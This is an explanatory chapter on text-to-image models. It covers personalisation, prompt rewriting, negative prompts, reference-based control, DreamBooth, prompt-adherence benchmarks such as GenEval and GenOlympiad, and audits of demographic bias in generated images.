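Kim and colleagues had more success with a more detailed reward. A vision-language model splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the oven pink?", and the reward for an image is the share answered yes. With longer training, the score for the model's first attempt rose from 0.84 to 0.89 on GenEval and from 0.38 to 0.59 on GenEval++. The method also rewards the model for checking and correcting its own images, so the detailed questions may not explain the whole gain.

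### Whose taste the model follows

Preference tuning requires a developer to decide whose preferences count. Midjourney has a house style but also lets users apply their own taste. The Decoder's article *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* reports how the company explained personalisation when it first tested the feature. Midjourney said that prompts leave many details open and that its algorithms filled them in with preferences that generally reflected the community's tastes and biases. Someone who types "a cup on a table" therefore gets a look that suits other Midjourney users.

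Midjourney users build a personal profile by choosing between pairs of images. According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start, is fairly stable by 200 and still improves with 2,000. Midjourney's *Personalization*, a help page for version 6, describes a setting from 0 to 1,000 that controls how strongly the profile affects the picture. Users can also share a code that lets someone else generate images with their taste.

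Midjourney's version 8.2 changed the house style and personalisation. It became the default on July 24, 2026, after a preview of about a month, according to VidMuse's *Midjourney 8.2*. Midjourney's *Version 8.2* promises bolder, more creative images, a closer match to personal taste and a larger pool of images to rate, but gives no measurements. Midjourney's *V8 Alpha*, the announcement of an earlier test version, recommends a "raw" setting for a plainer look.

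In that announcement, Midjourney also asked users to rate images to help improve the model, so people who rate many images may influence the default style more than those who rate none. Midjourney hasn't disclosed how it uses the ratings, for example whether it uses them to train a reward model or for preference optimisation.

Personalisation can also make results harder to repeat. In the first test version, a profile changed slightly as its owner rated more images, so the same prompt could later give a different look. A designer who needs a consistent series can keep a separate profile for the project and stop adding ratings to it.

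## Specifying an image and measuring whether the model complied

A personal profile sets a general look, but most users also want particular things in the picture. They can describe these things, show the system an example, mark where each should go, or train the model on them. Each method controls some parts of the image, and the model determines the rest.

### Prompts and prompt rewriting

A prompt works well for describing anything that has a common name, but badly for exact shapes and positions. "Three red cups to the left of a blue teapot" specifies the objects, their number, their colours and a rough arrangement. Describing the exact curve of a handle would take far more words, and the model probably wouldn't follow them exactly.

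Hosted products usually have a language model rewrite the prompt, mainly because generators trained on long captions do badly with short ones. The rewritten prompt might be "Three red enamel cups stand in a row on a pale wooden table. To their right is a blue enamel teapot." This makes the arrangement clearer and leaves out the spoon. It also adds the enamel, the pale wooden table and the row, which the user never mentioned. Some providers use the same step to vary the people in images, as the next section explains.

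A rewriter can also solve part of the task. Given a prompt for a clock that shows the time 50 minutes after 11:20, an image model has to do the sum as well as draw the clock. A language model can do the sum first and rewrite the prompt as "a clock showing 12:10".

### Negative prompts

Many programs for running open-weight models have a second text box for things the user doesn't want. Guidance normally moves each prediction away from the one for an empty caption. With a negative prompt, the system moves it away from n, the prediction for the unwanted thing:

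g = n + w (c − n)

Suppose the prediction at a position beside a cup is 0.30 with the main prompt, 0.20 with an empty caption and 0.40 with the negative prompt "spoon". With a weight of 7.5, ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10, or 0.95. Replacing the empty caption with the negative prompt gives 0.40 + 7.5 × (−0.10), or −0.35, so the system moves in the opposite direction there.

A negative prompt has an advantage over writing "no spoon" in the main prompt, because the text encoder only has to recognise the word "spoon" and the formula handles the negation. But it makes spoons less likely without ruling them out. Pictures of spoons often contain cups, so steering away from spoons may also make cups less likely. At a weight of 1, n cancels out and leaves g = c, so a negative prompt has no effect on fast models that run without guidance.

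The user also has to foresee what will go wrong. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automates this part with a program that decodes a preview of the unfinished picture at several points during generation. A vision-language model lists what is missing from the preview and what doesn't belong. The program then adds some noise back, using the unwanted items as a negative prompt, and repeats the step with the missing items added to the main prompt. If an unwanted spoon starts to appear halfway through, the program can try to suppress it before the picture is finished.

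### Reference pictures, sketches and edits

A picture can specify things that are hard to put into words, such as a particular face or a fabric pattern. With a latent diffusion model, the simplest method is to start from the reference picture instead of from pure noise (t = 1). The program compresses the reference into a latent, mixes it with a chosen share of noise, t, as in training, and starts generation from that mixture. At t = 0.3, most of the reference survives, and the prompt can change little beyond textures and small details. At t = 0.8, only the rough layout and colours remain. A sketch can work the same way. Three red blobs and a blue one set the positions of the cups and the teapot, and the prompt specifies what the blobs represent. The user has to choose t carefully, because a low value preserves the clumsy drawing and a high one loses the layout.

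If one network processes both words and pictures, the user can ask for the teapot from one photograph and the lighting from another. Without such an instruction, the input doesn't indicate whether the user wants the object, the colours or the composition.

A user can change one part of a picture by marking a region. At each step, the program replaces everything outside the region with the original picture at the matching noise level, so only the inside changes. This lets a user turn one red cup green and leave the other two cups as they were. The result can still look wrong if the cup's red reflection on the teapot lies outside the region. Some systems treat the mark only as a hint and may change other parts of the picture as well.

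If the user doesn't mark a region to edit, the model usually regenerates the whole picture, so a request to change a cup may also slightly alter the teapot next to it. Over ten edits, these small changes can add up to a visibly different teapot. Starting from the original picture each time avoids this, but the user then has to ask for all the changes at once.

### Boxes and poses

Some systems accept a layout, a set of labelled boxes that show where each object should go. Others accept a stick figure that sets a person's pose. ControlNet, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, adds such inputs to an existing diffusion model. It freezes the original parameters and trains a copy of part of the network on images paired with poses, edge drawings or depth maps. The copy feeds its output into the original network through layers whose parameters start at zero, so it has no effect when training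 begins. This protects what the model has already learned.

Three boxes for cups and one for a teapot directly specify number and position, which models often get wrong when given only text. The boxes don't specify the material, the lighting or the direction of the handles, and the model may still put two cups in one box. Someone also has to draw the boxes, unless a language model does it from the prompt.

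### Training on a few photographs

No prompt can identify a particular family's teapot. Google researchers introduced DreamBooth in 2022 to handle such cases. The user supplies three to five photographs, and a program captions each with a phrase such as "a zxq teapot", where "zxq" is a made-up word that means almost nothing to the model. The program then trains the model a little longer on these photographs with the usual denoising loss. Afterwards, the user can ask for "a zxq teapot on a beach".

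Training on so few pictures can make the model draw that same teapot whenever anyone asks for a teapot. To prevent this, DreamBooth first generates pictures of ordinary teapots with the original model and mixes them into the training:

L = L_subject + λ L_class

The first term is the loss on the user's photographs, the second is the loss on the generated teapots, and λ sets the balance between them.

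DreamBooth fixes what the subject looks like and leaves the setting to the prompt. It can't supply what the training photographs don't show, such as the back of a teapot photographed only from the front. If the same tablecloth appears in every photograph, the model may learn it as part of the subject. The user also needs access to the model's parameters, or a provider that offers this kind of training.

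### Turning a prompt into checks

A user can see at a glance whether one picture fits the request. Developers who compare models have to judge thousands, so they break each prompt into yes-or-no checks. For "three red cups to the left of a blue teapot, no spoon", two flawed pictures might do as follows:

| Check | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| Are there exactly three cups? | No, four | Yes |
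| Is every cup red? | Yes | No, blue |
| Is there exactly one teapot? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the teapot blue? | Yes | No, red |
| Are all the cups to the left of the teapot? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the picture free of spoons? | Yes | No |
| Share of checks passed | 83% | 50% |
| Strict score | 0 | 0 |

A strict score gives credit only if a picture passes every check. This score is closer to what a user needs, but it falls quickly as prompts get longer. If errors were independent, a model that passes each check 95% of the time would pass all six checks 74% of the time and all of 20 checks 36% of the time.

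Checks can also have different weights. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) used one language model to write weighted checks for each picture and another to apply them. One prompt described a green, car-shaped mailbox with an address sign and four wheels. The picture from Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 earned 44 of 54 points, missing the 10 for looking like a car. It then lost 17 points for three faults, leaving 27, or 50%.

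The judge deducted 6 points for one of those faults, garbled lettering on the sign, but had already given the picture 10 points because the sign had exactly the right address. Without that contradictory penalty, the score would have been 61%.

### GenEval and its detector

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the source of many scores in earlier sections, performs such checks with an object detector. It has 553 short prompts, written from templates, for six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four objects of the same kind, one object in a given colour, two objects in given positions, and two objects in different colours.

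The detector finds the objects and draws a box around each. For counting, GenEval accepts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.9, because lower thresholds produced too many false detections. For colour, it cuts out each object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose the most likely colour. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. A picture passes only if everything the prompt specifies is right, and the overall score is the average pass rate across the six tasks. The detector can recognise 80 kinds of object, including cups and spoons but not teapots, so GenEval could not score the example prompt.

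On 1,200 pictures, GenEval's results matched human judgments 83% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIP scores, with the best cut-off for each task, matched human judgments 80% of the time. The best model in 2023 scored 0.61 overall, but no model scored above 15% on position or 35% on attribute binding.

Recent models score about 0.90, as Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) note in *GenOlympiad*. The true improvement is larger, because the detector has become worse at recognising correct pictures. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected more than 23,000 human judgements of pictures from eight models:

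| Model | GenEval's detector | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the first Nano Banana) scored lower than Bagel and Qwen-Image on GenEval, which checks images with an object detector, but people judged it the best of the three. Papers often report GenEval gains of 2 or 3 points, which are much smaller than the detector's errors.

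The detector was trained on ordinary photographs and has trouble with unusual viewpoints. Its rule for position can also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the two boxes overlap. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for following prompts with several requirements, reports that GPT-5.5 reviewed the 227 pictures from the method that GenEval had failed and judged that 190 of them met the prompt. GPT-5.5 didn't review the pictures that GenEval had passed, so this check couldn't find any that had been passed wrongly.

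### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues made GenEval 2 because people already accepted more than 94% of the best models' pictures on the original GenEval when a language model expanded the prompts. The new benchmark has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, numbers or relations). "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. Numbers go up to seven, and relations include "behind" and verbs such as "chasing".

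Qwen-Image did best in the human evaluation. With rewritten prompts, it got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be fully correct, which is close to the measured share. Rewriting the prompts raised the whole-prompt score from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image and from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1-dev, but by only about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

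The models drew objects and attributes well but did poorly on counting, verbs and positions. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right positions 60% of the time.

To score new models without human judges, Kamath and colleagues ask a vision-language model about each element and record the probability it gives to the right answer. For picture A, with its fourth cup, the six probabilities might be 0.10, 0.95, 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.98. Their ordinary average, 0.82, estimates the share of correct elements. Their geometric mean, the sixth root of their product, is only 0.66 because one low value pulls down the whole product. That is still higher than a strict score, which would be 0. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image averaged 44.6 by the geometric mean, while people accepted 31.0% of its pictures.

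Given one correct and one incorrect picture, the geometric mean ranks them correctly about 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for a single question about the whole prompt. The single question also worked less well on pictures from generators newer than the judge. Separate questions were less affected, though they may also become less reliable as generators change.

### How far automatic judges agree with people

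A less favourable result comes from Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *SANEval*. Four people rated 500 pictures from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts, and the researchers compared the ratings with three automatic scores. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no linear relationship:

| Automatic score | Correlation with rounded average rating | With unrounded average rating |
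|---|---|---|
| SANEval | 0.222 | 0.104 |
| T2I-CompBench++ | −0.016 | −0.005 |
| GenEval | −0.030 | −0.027 |

The four raters agreed well with each other, so inconsistent ratings don't explain the low correlations. SANEval's correlation halved when the researchers stopped rounding the average ratings, a change that would hardly affect a strong correlation. For counting, GenEval's correlation was −0.220, so people tended to give slightly lower ratings to images with higher GenEval scores.

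These figures are hard to compare with GenEval's original 83% agreement, which came from yes-or-no verdicts on simpler pictures made by older models. Some of SANEval's prompts ask for more than ten objects. A manual review found that 96.6% of the objects SANEval's detector reported were correct. But the reviewers didn't look for objects the detector had missed, and those can make a count just as inaccurate.

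Vision-language models judge images more accurately when they have to mark their evidence. Hu and colleagues asked a model 117 difficult questions, such as how many blue caps a picture contained, and its answers matched human ones 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when they had the model draw a box around each cap, check the boxes and redraw any that were wrong, and left the counting to an ordinary program.

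### Spatial relations in long prompts

*Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested spatial relations in more detail with a benchmark called SpatialGenEval. Each of its 1,230 prompts has about 60 words and covers ten skills. One prompt describes a squirrel on a left-hand branch dropping an acorn towards another squirrel, with an owl partly hidden in its tree hole and an oak much taller than a nearby log. A vision-language model that hasn't seen the prompt answers ten multiple-choice questions about the picture. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%.

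The best of 23 models, Seedream 4.0, scored 62.7%. It scored 80.2% for attributes and 57.2% for position, but only 32.1% for comparisons such as "much taller than" and 33.8% for one object partly hiding another. The judge's accuracy against human answers was 80.4% overall, but it was least accurate, at 73.3%, on questions about comparison, closeness and hidden objects, so some of the lowest scores may reflect its mistakes. All 23 models date from 2025 or earlier.

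### GenOlympiad

GenOlympiad, published in October 2026, tests newer models on 801 much harder prompts, which average 199 words. Each prompt has some easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice, and about two hard ones, such as whether there are exactly 23. A picture that fails any easy question gets 0. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that pass every question, easy and hard.

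The table gives strict scores for Nano Banana Pro, the best image model in the test, and for GPT-Image-2.5, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra wrote web-page code that drew the pictures.

| Ability and example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | GPT-6 Astra, code |
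|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (12 lines that all end in "-ation") | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 |
| Counterfactual instructions (a team celebrates losing) | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 | 38.4 |
| Symbolic systems (a molecule drawn from its code) | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| World knowledge (national flags) | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 27.5 |
| Physical consistency (where water jets land) | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 25.6 |
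| Quantity and precision (35 objects) | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning (three-point perspective) | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 | 26.7 |
| Latent computation (23 dice that add up to 131) | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| Long-range consistency (the same ring in every comic panel) | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| Overall | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 | 40.5 |

Nano Banana Pro's low scores come from prompts selected to be hard, so they don't mean that it fails three-quarters of ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues tried about 1,600 ideas on five image models and kept only those that had low average scores and that no more than two models solved completely. In the test by Abdoli and colleagues, which gave partial credit, the same model scored 84.8 out of 100 on 48 detailed descriptions of real photographs.

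The selection also makes some comparisons unfair. GPT-Image-2, the previous OpenAI model, was one of the five used to find hard prompts, but GPT-Image-2.5 was not, so the rise from 10.2 to 14.9 between the two may overstate the improvement. The scoring may also favour weaker models. When the judge couldn't mark its evidence reliably, Hu and colleagues left the picture out instead of giving it 0, and this happened more often with weaker models.

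### Planning and drawing

Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score without any change to the image model. The gain was largest for latent computation, where the prompt implies a result without stating it, so much of the model's original failure on these prompts came from failing to plan the image. For example, if a prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, a language model can work out that sixteen sixes and seven fives would do, and the image model then only has to draw them.

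Longer wording alone doesn't produce this gain. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model built for rewriting prompts, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did better because it could solve the problems in the prompts.

Rewriting the prompts seems to have made little difference to spatial reasoning. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, but this is weak evidence of harm because a second run with the original prompts scored 16.5, and the score with partial credit barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3.

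GPT-5.6 Sol wrote prompts for GPT-Image-2.5 in one test and code to draw the images in another, which helps separate planning from drawing. The scores were nearly the same for text, counterfactual instructions and latent computation, so the image model could carry out a correct plan in those categories about as well as code could. Code did much better on spatial reasoning (28.2 compared with 12.5) and symbolic systems (42.3 compared with 30.4), and somewhat better on quantity. In these three categories, the image model probably failed to follow some adequate plans. Code also scored higher on world knowledge, but the coding models had internet access, which may explain the difference.

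GPT-4.1 rated pictures drawn with code as less attractive, giving those from both coding models an average of 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. Even GPT-6 Astra failed most of the prompts. A loop can draw exactly 35 caps, but the language model still has to work out where they go and which objects hide others.

### Why models get counts, colours, positions and absences wrong

Chance contributes to all of these errors. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute some failures to random starting noise that suits the prompt badly, and to the lack of a step in ordinary generation that corrects mistakes. A model that gets a prompt right 30% of the time has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries. *RAISE* (2026) describes a system that checks pictures against the prompt's requirements and keeps revising them. It scored 0.94 on GenEval without retraining.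 More attempts don't help if the model never succeeds or the checker can't identify a correct picture.

The best-supported cause of counting errors is that training rarely rewards the right number. Few captions state a number, and the denoising loss doesn't measure whether the count is correct. Liu and colleagues nearly doubled a model's counting score by rewarding correct counts, without changing its architecture. Abdoli and colleagues blame the architectures because none of them explicitly represents an exact number, but they didn't test this explanation. It has some support, since the improvement from tuning carried over only partly to numbers larger than those the model had trained on. It is unclear whether more examples would close this gap.

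Errors in attribute binding come partly from text encoders that don't reliably link each colour to its object. Wang, Hu and colleagues call the encoder a key determinant of spatial ability too, because models with language-model encoders did better than older ones that used only CLIP. But the newer models also differ in size and training data. The separate GenEval scores that Shahabadi and colleagues report suggest that the encoder is only part of the explanation:

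| Model | Text encoder | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | CLIP | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| PixArt-α | T5 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Flux-Dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Infinity-2B | T5 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Infinity-8B | T5 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The two Infinity models use the same encoder, but the larger one scores more than twice as high on position and clearly higher on binding. The generator also has to learn to use the encoder's output.

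Training again seems to explain errors in position, since web captions rarely state spatial relations. Wang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 15,400 pictures with detailed spatial descriptions, which raised their SpatialGenEval scores by 4 to 6 points. The training prompts came from the same procedure as the test prompts, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. Training works very well for simple relations such as "left of", as the near-perfect position score after reward tuning showed. Size comparisons and hidden objects are harder, and all three fine-tuned models still scored about 35% or less on both. Better captions might fix this, or generators might need a way to represent a scene in three dimensions.

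The most likely reason models draw a spoon when the prompt says not to is that captions almost never mention what is absent. This explanation has the least direct support of the four, because it rests on caption counts and on tests of models that interpret images rather than generate them. Negative prompts and prompt rewriting avoid the problem without teaching the generator what "no" means. GenEval, GenEval 2, SANEval and SpatialGenEval have no category for absent objects, and GenOlympiad doesn't score them separately, so these benchmarks don't measure how often current models draw objects that the prompt excludes.

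## Predicting what the model supplies when the prompt is silent

The prompt for three red cups and a blue teapot does not specify the table, the light, the period or the viewpoint. The model fills these gaps with whatever usually accompanied similar words in its training data, though tuning and guidance modify those defaults.

A user may want to predict whether the model can draw something at all, such as a samovar in place of the teapot. They may also want to know what the picture will usually look like, or how often something unusual will appear, such as a cup with two handles. Each prediction needs its own evidence, because a model can draw samovars well and still almost never show one unless the prompt mentions it.

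### Whether the model can draw it

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu et al., 2024) tested whether models do better on concepts that are common in their training data. The researchers took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also some activities and scenes, from 27 standard tests. They counted an image-caption pair toward a concept only if a program found the concept in the caption and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They did this for five training datasets and compared the counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

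Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency f:

performance ≈ a + b log₁₀ f

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same amount, b. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of samovars raised accuracy by 8 points, the next 8 points would take another 9,000 pictures, and the 8 after that another 90,000. For CLIP, the pattern held even after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic pairs.

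More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, so switching to another model trained on web data may not help. Udandarao and colleagues collected 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, and found that CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate on them than on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion models drew the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and couldn't draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

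The evidence for image generators is weaker than for CLIP. The main comparison used aesthetic scores, which can be high even when the image shows the wrong bird. Human ratings from an earlier project showed inconsistent trends, so the researchers ran a small study in which six people compared headshots of 360 public figures, generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, with reference photographs. Accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often the name appeared in captions. But famous people probably also have clearer and more varied portraits online, so the number of pictures may not be the only cause.

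In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the number of training images at which a face or art style becomes recognisable. They generated 1,000 images for each of several hundred people and artists with three versions of Stable Diffusion, then measured how closely the results resembled the training pictures. The resemblance jumped at between 234 and 527 training images for faces, and between 112 and 241 for art styles. Udandarao and colleagues had found a steady climb, but Verma and colleagues used software that specifically detects jumps, so the two results don't really conflict.

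Some people didn't fit the pattern. The model drew the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although only 172 training images had her name in that spelling. Another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie Newton". It drew Cacee Cobb badly despite 706 images, perhaps because she was alone in only six of them. The thresholds come from comparing different people, because training a new model for each number of images would have cost too much.

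A model that can draw two things separately may fail to combine them. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns, where the usual look of a dolphin suppresses the rare attribute. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the frequency of individual concepts predicts how well CLIP handles combinations that were missing from its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) adds that single frequencies aren't enough, and also measures how often two concepts appear together compared with chance:

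PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

The value is positive for pairs that appear together more often than they would by chance, as cups and teapots surely do, and negative for pairs that appear together less often. Both papers test models that interpret pictures, so they provide only indirect evidence about models that generate them.

Developers can change which rare things a model learns by removing or adding training examples. *LACON* (2026) attributes some poor pictures of rare concepts to quality filters that discarded the relevant examples. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes training small add-on models on a few images of rare subjects and styles, using them to generate more, and mixing a small share of the results into the main model's training.

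Failure is easiest to predict for things that appeared after training ended. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 prompts about people, products and events in the news in July 2026, such as a newly redesigned drinks bottle. An automatic judge scored the pictures mainly on whether the new thing looked right. GPT-Image-2 scored 26.4 and Nano Banana Pro 26.1. The researchers then trained a program to search the web for a reference picture, check it against news reports and crop it. With these references, Nano Banana Pro scored 58.9. The program found a correct reference for only 67.2% of the prompts, partly because searches for a new product often return last year's version.

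Search helps less when the model already has the knowledge. *Gen-Searcher* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on prompts about science, history and popular culture, a similar program raised Qwen-Image's score by about 16 points but Nano Banana Pro's by only about 3.

### What the picture usually looks like

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a way to find a model's habits without deciding in advance what to look for. They gave the captions of real photographs to four older models, including two versions of Stable Diffusion, and compared each generated picture with the original. They used a neural network to break the pictures down into 32,000 visual concepts and scored each concept from 0 to 1, where 0.5 meant it was equally strong in the real and generated pictures.

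Bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents scored below 0.1, so the models left them out far too often. Palm trees and wood-textured backgrounds scored above 0.9. A user who doesn't mention a table might therefore get a wooden one, at least from these models.

Most users can't run such an analysis, but they can generate a batch of images with different seeds and count what appears. The count is more informative when the batch is larger.

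### How many images to count

Suppose 80 of 100 images of "a doctor" show men. If the user generated another 100, the count might be 76 or 85. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true share, calculated by a method that captures it about 95% of the time. For an observed share p in n images, a good approximation is the Wilson interval:

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

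where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 100, this gives about 71% to 87%. The interval shrinks slowly as the batch grows:

| Images showing men | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77% to 82% |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | 79% to 81% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many images. Ten images can't even show reliably that most of the doctors are men.

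Detecting rare outputs takes much larger batches. If a fraction r of images is bad, the chance of seeing none in n independent images is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for r of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A tester who finds no bad images in 3,000 can rule out rates above about 0.1%, but a true rate of 0.1% would still produce about 1,000 bad images in a million. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million images with no bad ones.

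These calculations assume that the tester samples images at random from the same prompts, model and settings that people will use. Finding no problems with "a doctor" is weak evidence about "a doctor at a party", and a provider can update a hosted model the day after the test.

### Why fixing the seed doesn't help

For a typical diffusion model, the finished picture x depends on the starting noise ε, the prompt's embeddings c and the settings s:

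x = G(ε, c, s)

The seed fixes only ε. Keeping it is useful for repeating a good result or for testing the effect of one setting.

If the user changes "teapot" to "coffee pot", c changes, and so does the model's prediction at every step. Small differences early in generation can alter the layout that later steps build on. The new picture may keep the old table and light or lose both, and the user has to run the model to find out. The user also learns almost nothing from a single seed about how often the model produces a given result. If seed 42 produces a woman for "a doctor", other seeds may still produce men 80% of the time.

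### Early audits of how models draw people

Researchers have studied defaults most closely in pictures of people. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) found that prompts mentioning only a trait, an occupation or an object could produce stereotyped pictures. The stereotypes often persisted even when users asked for something different. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), a 2023 audit by Luccioni and colleagues covered about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models, and found that the pictures showed mostly men and mostly white people.

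Nationality prompts showed similar defaults. Wolfe and Caliskan found that models like CLIP associated being American with being white, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026). When such a model guided an image generator with a prompt about national identity, the generator could lighten the skin of a Black person in the starting picture.

Some early audits were very small. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) describes one that used 99 images from nine generators and found that most of the doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists shown were men. It also found large differences between generators, but it averaged only 11 images per generator. Even if all 11 images from a generator showed men, the true share of men in that generator's output could be as low as about 72%.

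### Whether models exaggerate their training data

Several researchers concluded that models amplify the biases in their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why a model trained to fit its data would do that. They measured amplification as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. In their example, women make up 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The amplification is 40 − 25, or 15 points.

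But unlike the test prompts, many training captions mentioned gender, which people often do when it is unexpected. Captions gave the gender of 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. A prompt for "a mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the pictures with those captions show fewer women. Women made up 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions didn't mention gender, the same share as in the generated images.

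Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for 62 occupations with training captions that were progressively more like the prompts:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
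| Both conditions | 4.35 points |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared. When the researchers used training captions as prompts, almost none remained. This is good evidence that the mismatch in wording caused most of the effect, but a user who types "an engineer" still gets images of women 10% of the time.

The settings used to generate images also affect how strongly a model reproduces bias in its training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on data with a known bias, such as handwritten digits that each appeared mostly on a particular background colour. With weak guidance and few steps, the generated digits appeared on their usual colours less often than in the training data. With strong guidance, they did so more often, even though the model's parameters were the same.

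For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced men between 94.9% and 98.7% of the time as the researchers varied the number of steps, so the share of women varied about fourfold. An audit of an open-weight model should report settings such as the number of steps, and users who change them can't assume the audit's results still apply.

Roos and colleagues also point out that comparing pictures with real-world statistics, as Bianchi and colleagues did, can't show whether a model amplified the bias in its data or just copied it. This matters because more balanced training pictures would help with copied bias, while different settings or more specific prompts might be enough to fix the amplification.

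### What recent audits found

Gupta and Brown's September 2026 audit covers four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 images of each of 20 occupations from every model. The share of men was 77.0% for version 1.5, 77.3% for 2.1, 81.0% for SDXL and 70.1% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. With 2,000 images per model, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the rise in SDXL and the fall in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium are unlikely to be due to chance. Women make up about 48% of scientists in the United States but 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures, depending on the model.

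The program DeepFace classified the people by apparent gender. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, so the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Errors at that rate couldn't explain the result for scientists, though they could matter for occupations close to an even split.

Gupta and Brown also report that newer models are more sensitive to wording. Across five wordings of each prompt, the standard deviation of the share of men rose from 9.6 points in the oldest model to 13.3 in the newest. But each wording had only 20 images. If the true share were 70% for every wording, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the rise is weak evidence that newer models are more sensitive.

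*BiasIG* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about SDXL. It tested eight open models and found that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were relatively balanced by sex but poor on racial diversity. The two audits used different prompts and measures. A model that draws nurses as women and pilots as men can look balanced on average, so the result for a particular prompt is more useful than an overall score.

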